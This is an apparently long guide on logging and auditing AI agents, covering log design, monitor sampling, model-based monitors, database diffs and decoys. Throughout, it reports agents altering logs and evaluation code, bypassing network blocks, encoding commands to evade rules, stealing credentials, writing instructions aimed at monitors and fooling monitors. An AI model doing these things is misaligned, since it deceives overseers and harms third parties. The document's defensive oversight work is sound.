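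**Credential and approval.** The credential shows which permissions the agent was using, so a switch from an ordinary account to an administrator's would stand out. The record of an approval needs to identify the exact action. A supervisor who clicked "yes" to "update the customer's address" did not approve a change to C-2291, but someone reading a log that records only the click could conclude that they did. TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no way to link an approval to the action it authorised.

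The operator should log the **destination of outgoing traffic** and how much data went out. An alert on outbound traffic, which would have caught the stray connections in Anthropic's tests, needs the destination. The network is a better source for both than the agent's software, because an agent that writes and runs a script can open connections that don't appear in its tool log.

**Model and prompt versions.** *Task Success Is Not Enough* suggests that an operator that switched from GPT-5.4 to DeepSeek V3.2 could triple its side effects with little change in task completion. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps because a provider may direct a general model name to a newer version. Its agent span can hold the full system prompt but has no field for a prompt version, so the operator should add a version number. When someone finds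 a damaged record, the versions narrow down which other runs to search.

### What an action log can miss

**Shared credentials.** If the support agent, a billing agent and six employees share a database login, the database's change log will identify the login but not who used it. Including the agent's identifier in a trace does not fully solve this, because the agent's software supplies the identifier and the database may have no way to check it. Some tools do not authenticate callers at all. TinyFish cites a paper reporting that none of the roughly 2,000 MCP servers it scanned had authentication. The remedy is to give each agent its own credential, preferably one that expires at the end of the run, and to require the tool to record it.

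**Subagents and outside contractors.** An agent may hand part of its job to another agent. If the second one runs on an outside service, the operator's trace may contain only a request, a wait and an answer. Wang makes a similar point about gateways, which are programs that sit between agents and models and log what passes through. A gateway can't record local tool use or calls that bypass it, and spans don't appear unless the software at each layer produces them. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway.)

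When a contractor is involved, as Irregular was in Anthropic's tests, the contract should specify who keeps which logs, who reads them, and how quickly the other party can get a copy.

**Agents may alter logs they have access to.** METR found falsified passages in OpenAI's transcripts, and Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents changed evaluation code so that it reported success. The software that carries out the tool call should therefore write the log, on a machine the agent can't reach, with a credential that can add entries but not edit or delete them.

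An operator can also make tampering visible by chaining the entries together. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry before it as well:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards, so the operator needs to copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system regularly. The chain does not detect entries that were false when written or actions that were never logged.

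A trace ends when the agent stops, but the agent can leave behind a scheduled job, a mail-forwarding rule, a new account or a published file. In the PyPI case, the transcript could show the upload, but the harm came when other systems ran the package. The log should list anything the agent created that will outlast the run, along with the run's identifier and a date by which someone must review or remove it. Finding out what these items did later requires checking the systems themselves.

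### How much to keep, and for how long

Logging every step in full often takes less storage than you might expect. If the support agent takes 30 steps on a ticket and each step adds 2 kilobytes of text, one run takes 60 kilobytes. At 20,000 runs a month, the logs come to 1.2 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

Logs grow much faster when the software records the same text more than once. On each call to the model, an agent usually sends the whole conversation so far, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds all of it. With *n* steps that each add *m* kilobytes, the log grows to *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes instead of *m* × *n*. That is 930 kilobytes a run rather than 60 for the support agent, and about a gigabyte rather than 2 megabytes for an agent that takes a thousand steps. Storing each message once and referring back to it avoids nearly all of this extra growth.

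Operators of busy web services often save money by keeping only a random sample of traces, which works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. The next table compares the options for the support agent from the earlier example, which overwrites five strangers' records a month. The figures are based on four changes per run and 1 kilobyte for a full entry for each change.

| Policy | Data per month | Harmful edits kept, out of 5 |
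|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.2 GB | 5 |
| Keep a random 1% of runs | 12 MB | 0.05 on average |
| Keep every state-changing action | 80 MB | 5 |

The company has a 95% chance of keeping none of the five with the 1% sample, and a 59% chance even with a 10% sample.

Recording every state-changing action is the best trade-off of the three options, but it can miss harmful actions that only read data. The port sweep at OpenAI and the scan of 9,000 internet targets by Anthropic's model might count as reads, since neither needed to change anything on the target machines. Copying out a customer list might also count as a read. A sensible compromise is to record changes in full, along with the user's request and the agent's instructions, and to keep a short entry for each read and outgoing connection that gives the destination and amount of data but not the content.

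Tracing software often decides whether to keep a trace when a run starts, before the agent has done anything. An operator that wants to record every change must either delay that decision until the run ends or send changes to a separate log that ignores sampling. OpenTelemetry similarly lets software upload message content to external storage whether or not the sampler keeps the span.

Privacy is a stronger argument against full capture than storage is. Support conversations contain names, addresses and complaints, and a log of earlier states also collects data about people who never used the agent. For example, the entry that protects Reid contains his old address. OpenTelemetry suggests that production systems store the content separately, put only a reference to it in the trace, and restrict access to the store. Wang adds that, before turning capture on, an operator should decide which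 environments it covers, what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

Removing account numbers from the log would protect privacy but would also remove the mismatch that exposes the bad edit. It would be better to keep the account numbers, or replace them with consistent codes, and delete free text sooner. The company could also replace the two addresses with fingerprints. It could still prove that the record changed, but it would need a backup to restore the original address.

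Operators must keep logs for longer than harms take to discover. Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after the agent sent it, so an operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of it. One option is to delete conversations after a few weeks or months and keep the short log entries for a year or more. When someone reports a suspected harm, the operator should stop deleting records of the runs involved.

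### What people record and check in practice

Kirgis and colleagues report that most public benchmarks still publish only pass-or-fail results, but that prominent leaderboards such as SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, which test agents on software tasks, have begun to release logs as well.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, 12 of them daily. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The results of *VeriHarm-Bench* showed that relying on passing tests is a poor defence against side effects.

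Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. All 17 were regular users chosen for their experience, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. Interviews on this scale can show what habits exist, but not what share of operators keep action logs or which fields those logs contain. Watching an agent live leaves no record for later investigation unless the software is also logging.

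### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that changes billing addresses probably would not.

The record-keeping rule reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that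 produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk agents, it does not specify fields such as the record touched or its earlier state, so a log of tool names and times might comply but still not show a case like Reid's.

Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must keep them for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and data protection law can change the period. An operator whose supplier holds all the logs may therefore have no duty to keep any.

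None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Under the Act's amended timetable in *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amending law, available on EUR-Lex, did not change the wording of the three logging articles, but it allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those on record-keeping and on providers' retention of logs, for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products this affects.

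The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs and also requires that the period suit the system's purpose. Anthropic found the January 2026 intrusion about seven months after it happened. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost its records of the intrusion.

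## Reviewing logs with people and models

Logs help an operator detect problems only if a person or a program reads them, and there are usually far more logs than people can read. The operator can read a random sample, search for particular words or patterns, or have a model read every run. It can also combine these methods, using a quick filter to select a small share of runs for a more careful reader.

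### What a random sample can find

Suppose an operator has a million runs, 10 of them harmful, and its staff read a random 1%. Each harmful run has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so all ten stay out with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. That leaves about a 10% chance that the sample contains even one. If *k* runs are harmful and staff read a share *f* of all runs, then

chance of at least one harmful run in the sample = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

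The table applies this to the same million runs and assumes that each takes five minutes to read.

| Share read | Runs read | Hours of reading | Chance of at least one harmful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 830 | 10% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 8,300 | 65% |
| 26% | 260,000 | 21,700 | 95% |

The review in the last row would take one person about 12 years of full-time work, and it would probably still leave most of the ten harmful runs unread.

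Finding no harm in a sample is also weak evidence that harm is rare. If the true rate of harm is *p*, then *n* random runs are all harmless with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An operator that reads 10,000 runs and finds no harm can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300 harmful runs in a million. For the support company, a 1% sample of its 20,000 monthly tickets is only 200. The company has five damaged records a month, but finding none in that sample would only rule out more than about 300.

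The rule also holds only if the reader recognises every harmful run. If the reader catches half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the log shows only tool names and success codes, the reader will miss the overwritten address every time, so a clean sample gives no evidence about how often that harm occurs.

Sampling works much better when harm is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access deliberately switched on and safeguards off. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A reviewer who read the logs of ten runs chosen at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of those nine.

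An operator can improve its odds of finding a harmful run by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose 50,000 of the million runs made bulk changes or contacted an outside address, and eight of the ten harmful runs are among them. Reading 10,000 of those 50,000 gives an 83% chance of finding at least one harmful run, compared with 10% when the same number is drawn from all million. This depends on guessing correctly which runs are likely to be harmful, so it makes sense to read a small random sample of the rest too, which is one of the few ways to find a problem that nobody thought to look for.

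### Searching for words and patterns

A rule search checks every log entry against a fixed condition, such as a mismatch between the customer on the ticket and the record the agent edited. At the support company, this rule would flag all five bad edits in a month, along with some legitimate ones, such as when a customer asks the company to update a spouse's account too.

Someone has to think of a condition before a rule can check for it, and agents can reach the same result by routes that no rule describes. Shapiro (2026) reports in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI's coding agents have sometimes got around restrictions by encoding a command or handing it to another copy of the model. A rule that searches for the forbidden command would miss both. Rules are most useful once an operator knows what a harm looks like, for example from an incident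 report.

### Using a model as the reader

A model-based monitor is given the record of a run and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a verdict, often with a severity level. It can judge whether an edit fits a customer's request even when no rule covers the request's wording.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a large system of this kind that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. As Shapiro describes it, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call with its output, looking for actions that depart from what the user wanted or break internal rules. In about five months, it reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to look at each one. Many of the alerts were caused by staff deliberately testing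 the system.

The rare but severe behaviours OpenAI lists include deleting cloud storage, ending active processes and sending data to outside services without approval. In one run, an agent that could not log in to Slack took access keys from the computer's password store instead.

The monitor's recall is much less certain. It flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others that they had not. But employees report what they notice, so this tests the monitor mainly on obvious failures. It also caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage OpenAI's code in a test that OpenAI considers unrealistically easy in many ways. OpenAI cannot yet say with confidence how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

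IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reviews agent interactions after a session ends and aims to give a verdict within 30 minutes. This is quick enough for a support ticket, but the runs behind Anthropic's intrusions each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A monitor that waited for them to finish could have started reading a day too late. For long runs, an operator needs a monitor that reads the log in instalments. A monitor has to check any irreversible action before it takes effect. Anthropic has since built a monitor for its test environments that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

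Delay can build up after the monitor raises an alert. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, an innocent-sounding explanation like the one staff accepted for the port sweep in June would probably not have been enough to let the run continue.

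### Filtering first and reading closely afterwards

Running a strong model over every log is expensive. In a two-stage review, a cheap first stage checks every log and discards most of them, and a slower reviewer examines the rest. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful runs and the second identifies 90% of those, the review catches about 86% of harmful runs (0.95 × 0.90). The second stage cannot recover anything the first discards, so operators should set the first stage to pass on too many logs rather than too few.

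Kirgis and colleagues give similar advice about rare, serious events, such as an agent deleting a database. They recommend a procedure that minimises misses, because there will be few real cases and a person can easily tell them from false alarms. A wrong address is harder to confirm than a deleted database, because the reviewer has to compare the edit with the customer's request.

Anthropic's searches of its own records in 2026 are the largest published example. In July, the company used an AI agent to do the searching because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this approach missed the set of transcripts that included the January intrusion, so a better reading of the 141,000 would not have found it.

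Anthropic deliberately made the next search broad, gathering about 481 million transcripts that included training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to read in the second stage. At an assumed ten cents a transcript, the second stage would cost $920,000, while having Claude read all 481 million would cost $48 million.

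The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had not missed another intrusion of the same kind, although the company designed the search after studying those four. It is much weaker evidence about other harms. An agent that damages a record in its operator's own database may never contact a public address, so such a filter would discard the run. Milder harms could also go unmentioned. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police nearly three weeks after it published this result.

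Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would reveal little about how much harm the filter missed. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and found no harm, there could still be up to about 140,000 harmful transcripts among the 472 million discarded, by the rule of three. To learn what a filter misses, an operator has to plant harmful runs and count how many it discards.

### Which parts of the log a monitor should see

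Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. This monitor works offline, so it reads transcripts afterwards and does not block anything. One model looks for suspicious actions, and a second stage filters the results.

In one incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. In its written reasoning, the agent described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

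Seeing the agent's reasoning can sometimes help a monitor. In another incident, the monitor probably raised a flag only because the agent noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor did not react to the tool calls and results in that run, possibly because they did not make clear that anyone had been harmed. In the remaining incident, it flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

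The sensible response is to have the monitor read each run twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and to send the run to a reviewer if either reading produces a flag. This roughly doubles what the monitor costs to run and adds false alarms, but each reading covers a weakness of the other. Another of Anthropic's experiments supports including the reading without reasoning, because fresh copies of the model that saw only a single tool result were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

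Written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to leave its actual reasoning out of what it writes. An operator that buys its model from someone else has little control over how the model is trained.

The monitor also needs the limits of the task. When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. For the support agent, that means showing the monitor Reed's request and account number beside the edits.

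Everything in a transcript comes from the agent or from material the agent has read, and some of it may be misleading. OpenAI has recorded a handful of cases in which an agent wrote instructions aimed at a monitor or grader. Rein therefore argues that operators should treat transcripts as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other security system. The monitor should use the log's text as evidence and not follow any instructions in it.

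### Runs that never reach the monitor

Even an excellent monitor catches nothing in a run it does not read. The share of harm that an operator actually deals with depends on three quantities:

overall recall = share of harmful runs that reach the monitor × the monitor's recall × share of correct flags that staff act on

If these are 90%, 80% and 90%, overall recall is 65%. Raising coverage from 90% to 100% would bring it to 72%, and raising the monitor's own recall from 80% to 90% would bring it to 73%. Coverage is often easier to improve.

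In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of coding-agent traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage, mostly from custom or local set-ups. An outside exercise over the summer was less reassuring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks examining the system as it stood on and before 21 July. The two reviewers could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

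Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that an estimated 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. "Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor, so errors could still have stopped some of it. For coding agents the eligible share was 99.2%, but a gap in the system probably left around 10% of that traffic unmonitored between May and July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The estimate is rough because OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a better one. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the exercise began, and they fixed it during the exercise.

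The March figure and the later ones may not contradict each other, since they cover different periods and may not count the same traffic. But they show that a system with nominally almost complete coverage can lose a tenth of its input. An operator could detect a 10% gap on the first day by comparing the number of verdicts the monitor returned with a count of runs from a separate source, such as the model provider's bill.

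Coverage also mattered in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had been monitoring agents' reasoning for some time but had concentrated on coding use rather than research, and the agents that broke in were running in the research environment.

### Known incidents and unseen cases

OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, since the agents left a great deal of evidence, but the claim comes from a retrospective test. Designers of such a test already know what the monitor has to find, so they can adjust its instructions until it finds the incident. They can also make it as sensitive as they like without dealing with the false alarms.

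Anthropic ran into that last problem when it tested the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking. The classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but they also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The exercises were about hacking from the start, so the assignment triggered the classifiers as much as the harm did. Anthropic does not use them in its cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much.

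A monitor's failure on past incidents is more informative than its success, because hindsight can explain a success but not a failure. Anthropic's offline monitor missed an incident even though the company knew exactly where to look. Catching three out of three incidents would prove little even without hindsight, because a monitor that misses 63% of harmful runs would still do so 5% of the time.

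Outside reviewers can remove some of the designers' advantage, depending on what they can examine. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards such as monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

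Testing monitors on unseen cases provides better evidence than testing them on familiar incidents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers an outside test of this kind on Anthropic's monitors. The testers fooled the monitors with modest effort, though Anthropic would have caught the activity if it had also been monitoring the agents' notes. The test gave Anthropic something specific to fix, which a success on a familiar incident rarely does.

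An operator can run a small version of this test itself. Someone who did not design the monitor creates harmful runs in a copy of the system, mixes them with ordinary ones and keeps secret which runs were planted. For the support agent, these might include an address written to the wrong account, a refund paid twice and an email to the wrong customer. By the rule of three, if the monitor catches all of 30 planted runs, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of runs like them. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 300 planted runs, all caught. Real harms may be harder to catch, because the planted runs include only harms the tester thought of. The tester also has to replace any case that the designers have seen and adjusted the monitor to catch.

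## Checking the systems an agent touches

Even a monitor that catches every planted run is limited to what its log contains, and much of a log consists of tools' replies to the agent. A tool may return only "success" without listing other fields it changed, as *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warns. The reply can also be false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark whose software checks the format of each attempted change to a simulated health record, then reports success without making the change. Approvals have a similar weakness. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a rule requiring approval for an exact command does not identify which files the command will delete.

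An operator can examine the system that the agent's actions affected instead of relying on these replies. Reid's address is wrong in the customer database regardless of what the agent reported.

### Comparing a database before and after a run

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this approach to score agents on 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The procedure has five steps:

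1. Copy every table before the agent starts.
2. Copy every table again when it finishes.
3. Match the rows by their unique identifiers, and list those that the run added, deleted or modified.
4. Remove the changes that the task calls for, and fields that change by themselves, such as "last updated" times.
5. Treat whatever is left as a side effect.

For Reed's ticket, step 3 might produce this list, in which the details are invented:

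| Row | Change | Covered by Reed's request? |
|---|---|---|
| Reed's account | New address | Yes |
| Reed's saved card | Marked unverified | Yes, it follows from the new address |
| Confirmation email | Added | Yes |
| Reed's ticket | Closed | Yes |
| Reid's account | New address | No |
| Reid's saved card | Marked unverified | No |

The database automatically marks a card as unverified whenever the billing address changes, so the agent's log has no entry for either card. Someone who used the log to restore Reid's address would leave the card unverified, and Reid's next payment might fail. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) notes that one unintended write can trigger further changes where business rules connect records.

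Copying a large database for every ticket would be slow and expensive. Most databases can instead keep their own log of changes, with the old and new values of each changed row. The log also captures changes that are later undone. Chen and colleagues point out that their tests, which examine only the final state, miss a file permission that an agent widens and later restores.

Counting the accounts an agent changed takes less work than comparing their values. An address change should modify one customer account, but the agent modified two while handling Reed's ticket. The count would not reveal the error if the agent had edited Reid's account instead of Reed's.

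The comparison should extend beyond where the agent was supposed to work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 42% of 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files involved harm outside the project. An operator that can't compare every run could start with runs where the user asked for a cleanup. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) links 100 of the cases it classifies (22.9%) to requests for a "clean" or "tidy" result, which led agents to delete or reset things.

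Staff have to investigate any changes the check can't explain. Suppose 1% of the support company's 20,000 monthly tickets produce a harmless change of this kind, such as a requested edit to a spouse's account. Staff would examine about 200 harmless cases to find the five damaged records, a precision of 2.4%. At five minutes a case, the work would take about 17 hours a month.

### Vague requests and simultaneous changes

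Step 4 requires a list of what the task authorised. For routine work, the operator can write one list for each type of request. The list for an address change would include the address on the account named in the ticket, anything that changes automatically as a result, a confirmation to that customer and the ticket's status. A vague request such as "sort out my account" has no such list.

Careful people disagree about which writes should count. *Task Success Is Not Enough* had three outside annotators judge a sample of writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they reached no clear majority on some others. A narrower definition that counts only writes visible outside the user's workspace would roughly halve the benchmark's rate.

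Vague requests also cause more damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old code branches. They wrote each request in 32 versions and checked what changed in the system against a list of objects the agent should change and a list of those it must leave alone. Among runs in which the agent acted, it made the right changes and no others 67.9% of the time when the target was named exactly, but only 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest.

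The researchers knew the right target because they had designed the task, but an operator doesn't know it, so the comparison is weakest for the requests most likely to go wrong. For ambiguous requests, *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts any write before the agent asks a question as unauthorised, and operators could adopt the same rule. They could also keep a list of records that no support ticket should ever change.

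Simultaneous work also makes it hard to tell which run changed a record. Pysklo and colleagues give every run its own copy of the database, so all the differences come from one agent. In a live database, if runs last six minutes and the 20,000 tickets arrive evenly around the clock, about three runs are in progress at any moment, while employees make edits too. Comparing copies taken before and after Reed's ticket would show all these changes together. If each run has its own credential, the database's change log can show which changes that run made.

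Checking each change separately does not reveal harm that comes from their combination. For example, one agent might move a customer's orders to a second account just before another agent deletes that account as a duplicate. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests monitors on actions like these, which look harmless until a reviewer reconstructs the state of the surrounding system.

### Rules that must always hold

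An invariant is a rule that must hold no matter who makes a change or why. The support company could require that a customer's address never change without an address request from that customer. A nightly search of the database for violations would then find Reid's record, even if nobody knew which run had changed it. The rule must specify the type of request, because a rule that accepted any open ticket would miss the edit if Reid's ticket were about a password.

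Rules that count actions are useful for catching duplicates. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the programs that decide whether an agent has passed two benchmarks. One AppWorld task asks an agent to request money from three coworkers for a dinner. Abrich sent the last request twice, and the run still passed. The program checked who received a request and for how much, but didn't count the requests.

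Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks and confirmed six cases where a run with a duplicate write wrongly passed, all from two task designs. Adding one counting rule to each design caught all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. The benchmarks' checking programs were much better at detecting missing or incorrect work, rejecting 252 of 261 runs with such errors. The other nine turned out to be harmless.

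An operator's own checks may well have the same gap, because people naturally test for the requested change and forget to test that nothing else changed. Invariants also cover only what their designers thought of. In one of the runs Abrich used to test the counting rules, an agent added the right songs to a queue but also started the music, and no rule covered that.

A check also needs to store its evidence where it won't be erased. WorkArena, the other benchmark, uses a script in the web page to record edits to fields outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the record. When the checking program ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. In a smaller follow-up, a version that stored the record outside the page rejected all 12 such runs.

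### Reconciling two records

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity, as an accountant compares a company's ledger with its bank statement. The support company could compare the agent's action log with the database's change log every night. An entry found only in the action log may be a failed write. An entry found only in the database may be an automatic consequence, such as the unverified card, or the agent may have acted by a route its log doesn't cover.

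An agent's action log and the database it changes can differ a lot. Among AppWorld's published agent runs, Abrich found 29 that sent the same payment request twice, but the database held two identical requests in only six of them. An operator that relied on the action log would have apologised to many people who had received only one request.

Tasks that should change nothing are the easiest to reconcile. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* reports that, on tasks that asked only for information, one agent made unrequested writes in 9 of 465 runs and another in 2 of 466. Those counts come from the agents' requests and the platform's replies, so they could miss changes that appeared in neither. The support company could likewise check every ticket that contains only a question and investigate any where the agent changed a customer record.

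When an agent sends emails or makes payments, an outside provider often keeps a second record, such as the email service's list of sent messages or the payment processor's statement. These records are especially useful because the agent usually can't edit them.

### Decoy records

A decoy is a record that no legitimate task should touch, so any contact with it is suspicious. The support company could create fictional customers who never open a ticket. It would have to keep them out of real mailings and sales figures, and ignore access by backups and other routine jobs that read every account.

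In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 test scenarios around a similar idea. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old file with the only copy of important passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but three of the four products they tested deleted the password file. The researchers compared the files before and after each run. They also recorded the agents' internal actions, because comparing files would not reveal that an agent had read a sensitive one.

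Decoys have high precision but can have very low recall. Suppose 100 of the company's 100,000 accounts are decoys and the agent's stray edits land at random. If the agent made five stray edits a month, it would have only a 0.5% chance of touching a decoy that month. If it wrongly edited 5,000 accounts, the chance would be 99.3%. Decoys are therefore better at revealing widespread damage than single mistakes. Giving them names similar to real customers' should improve the odds of catching a case like Reid's, though.

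A decoy can also be a password or access key that gives no access and raises an alert when someone tries it. Such decoys might work well against agents that collect credentials. One of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could make changes on the platform, and posted the credentials for other agents to use.

### Outgoing traffic and shared services

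The operator can compare its record of outgoing traffic with the destinations that each type of task needs. A support agent that changes billing addresses might need the customer database and an email service, so a connection to anything else is worth investigating.

The record has to cover every machine that can reach the internet, including those that agents use only indirectly. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package service, which had wider access. Traffic records from the agent's sandbox would have shown contact with an approved internal service, while records of the service's outgoing connections would have revealed much more. The blocked attempt was also worth investigating, because the task did not require internet access.

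Even a complete record of an agent's traffic may not show every site it gets information from, because the operator's record would list only the services the agent contacted directly. In one OpenAI run, the agent used a public screenshot service to fetch information from Hugging Face and then read the text out of the image.

Operators should track each agent's load on shared services separately. The takeover of OpenAI's package service eventually came to light when high traffic caused an outage. Many workloads used the same credential, so counting traffic by credential could not have shown which agents were responsible. A separate limit for each run could have triggered an alert while the service was still working.

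An operator can't detect an agent that makes few requests by monitoring load, so the operator should also compare the service's accounts, add-ons, settings and folders with an approved list. Agents created a lasting user account on the package service more than a week before the outage, and a daily comparison could have found it. On the second message board, agents wrote their messages as folder names, which a search of file contents would have missed but a list of new folders would have included.

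Shared systems deserve the most frequent checks. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorised scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring settings. The rate for every other type of system was 37.6% or lower. Changing a shared setting to fix one service can affect every other service that uses it.

### How often tests find damage

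The tests below check system state, recorded actions or both. Their results vary widely, largely because their designers made harm more or less tempting.

| Test | What counts as damage | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One specified harm, visible in the final state | 58.2% of runs completed the task and did damage | Selected tasks had already led weaker agents to do damage |
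| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Writes the user did not authorise | 15.2% of all runs; 12.8% of those that met the goal | Tasks contain traps, such as two similar emails |
| Ji and colleagues | Wrong target or excessive scope | 27.0–46.3% of runs | Most requests are deliberately vague |
| Qu and colleagues | Forbidden changes and sensitive reads | 0.2–27.7% of runs | Every scenario contains a trap |
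| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* | Any write on an information-only task | 0.4–1.9% of runs | Covers only one simple kind of side effect |

About 61% of the runs that completed the task in Chen and colleagues' tests did the specified damage. The share that caused any harm could be higher, because each test checks for only one harm.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks. It flagged known dangerous commands and applied general rules against destroying files, leaking sensitive data and gaining unauthorised access. Even the best model broke a rule in more than 54% of runs, but some of the tasks contain planted malicious instructions, so we can infer little about ordinary work from this rate.

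These rates can still help an operator choose between agents. The software around the model appears to matter a great deal. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs with one product, which stops to ask the user before continuing, and in 27.7% with another.

### Harms that leave no changed row

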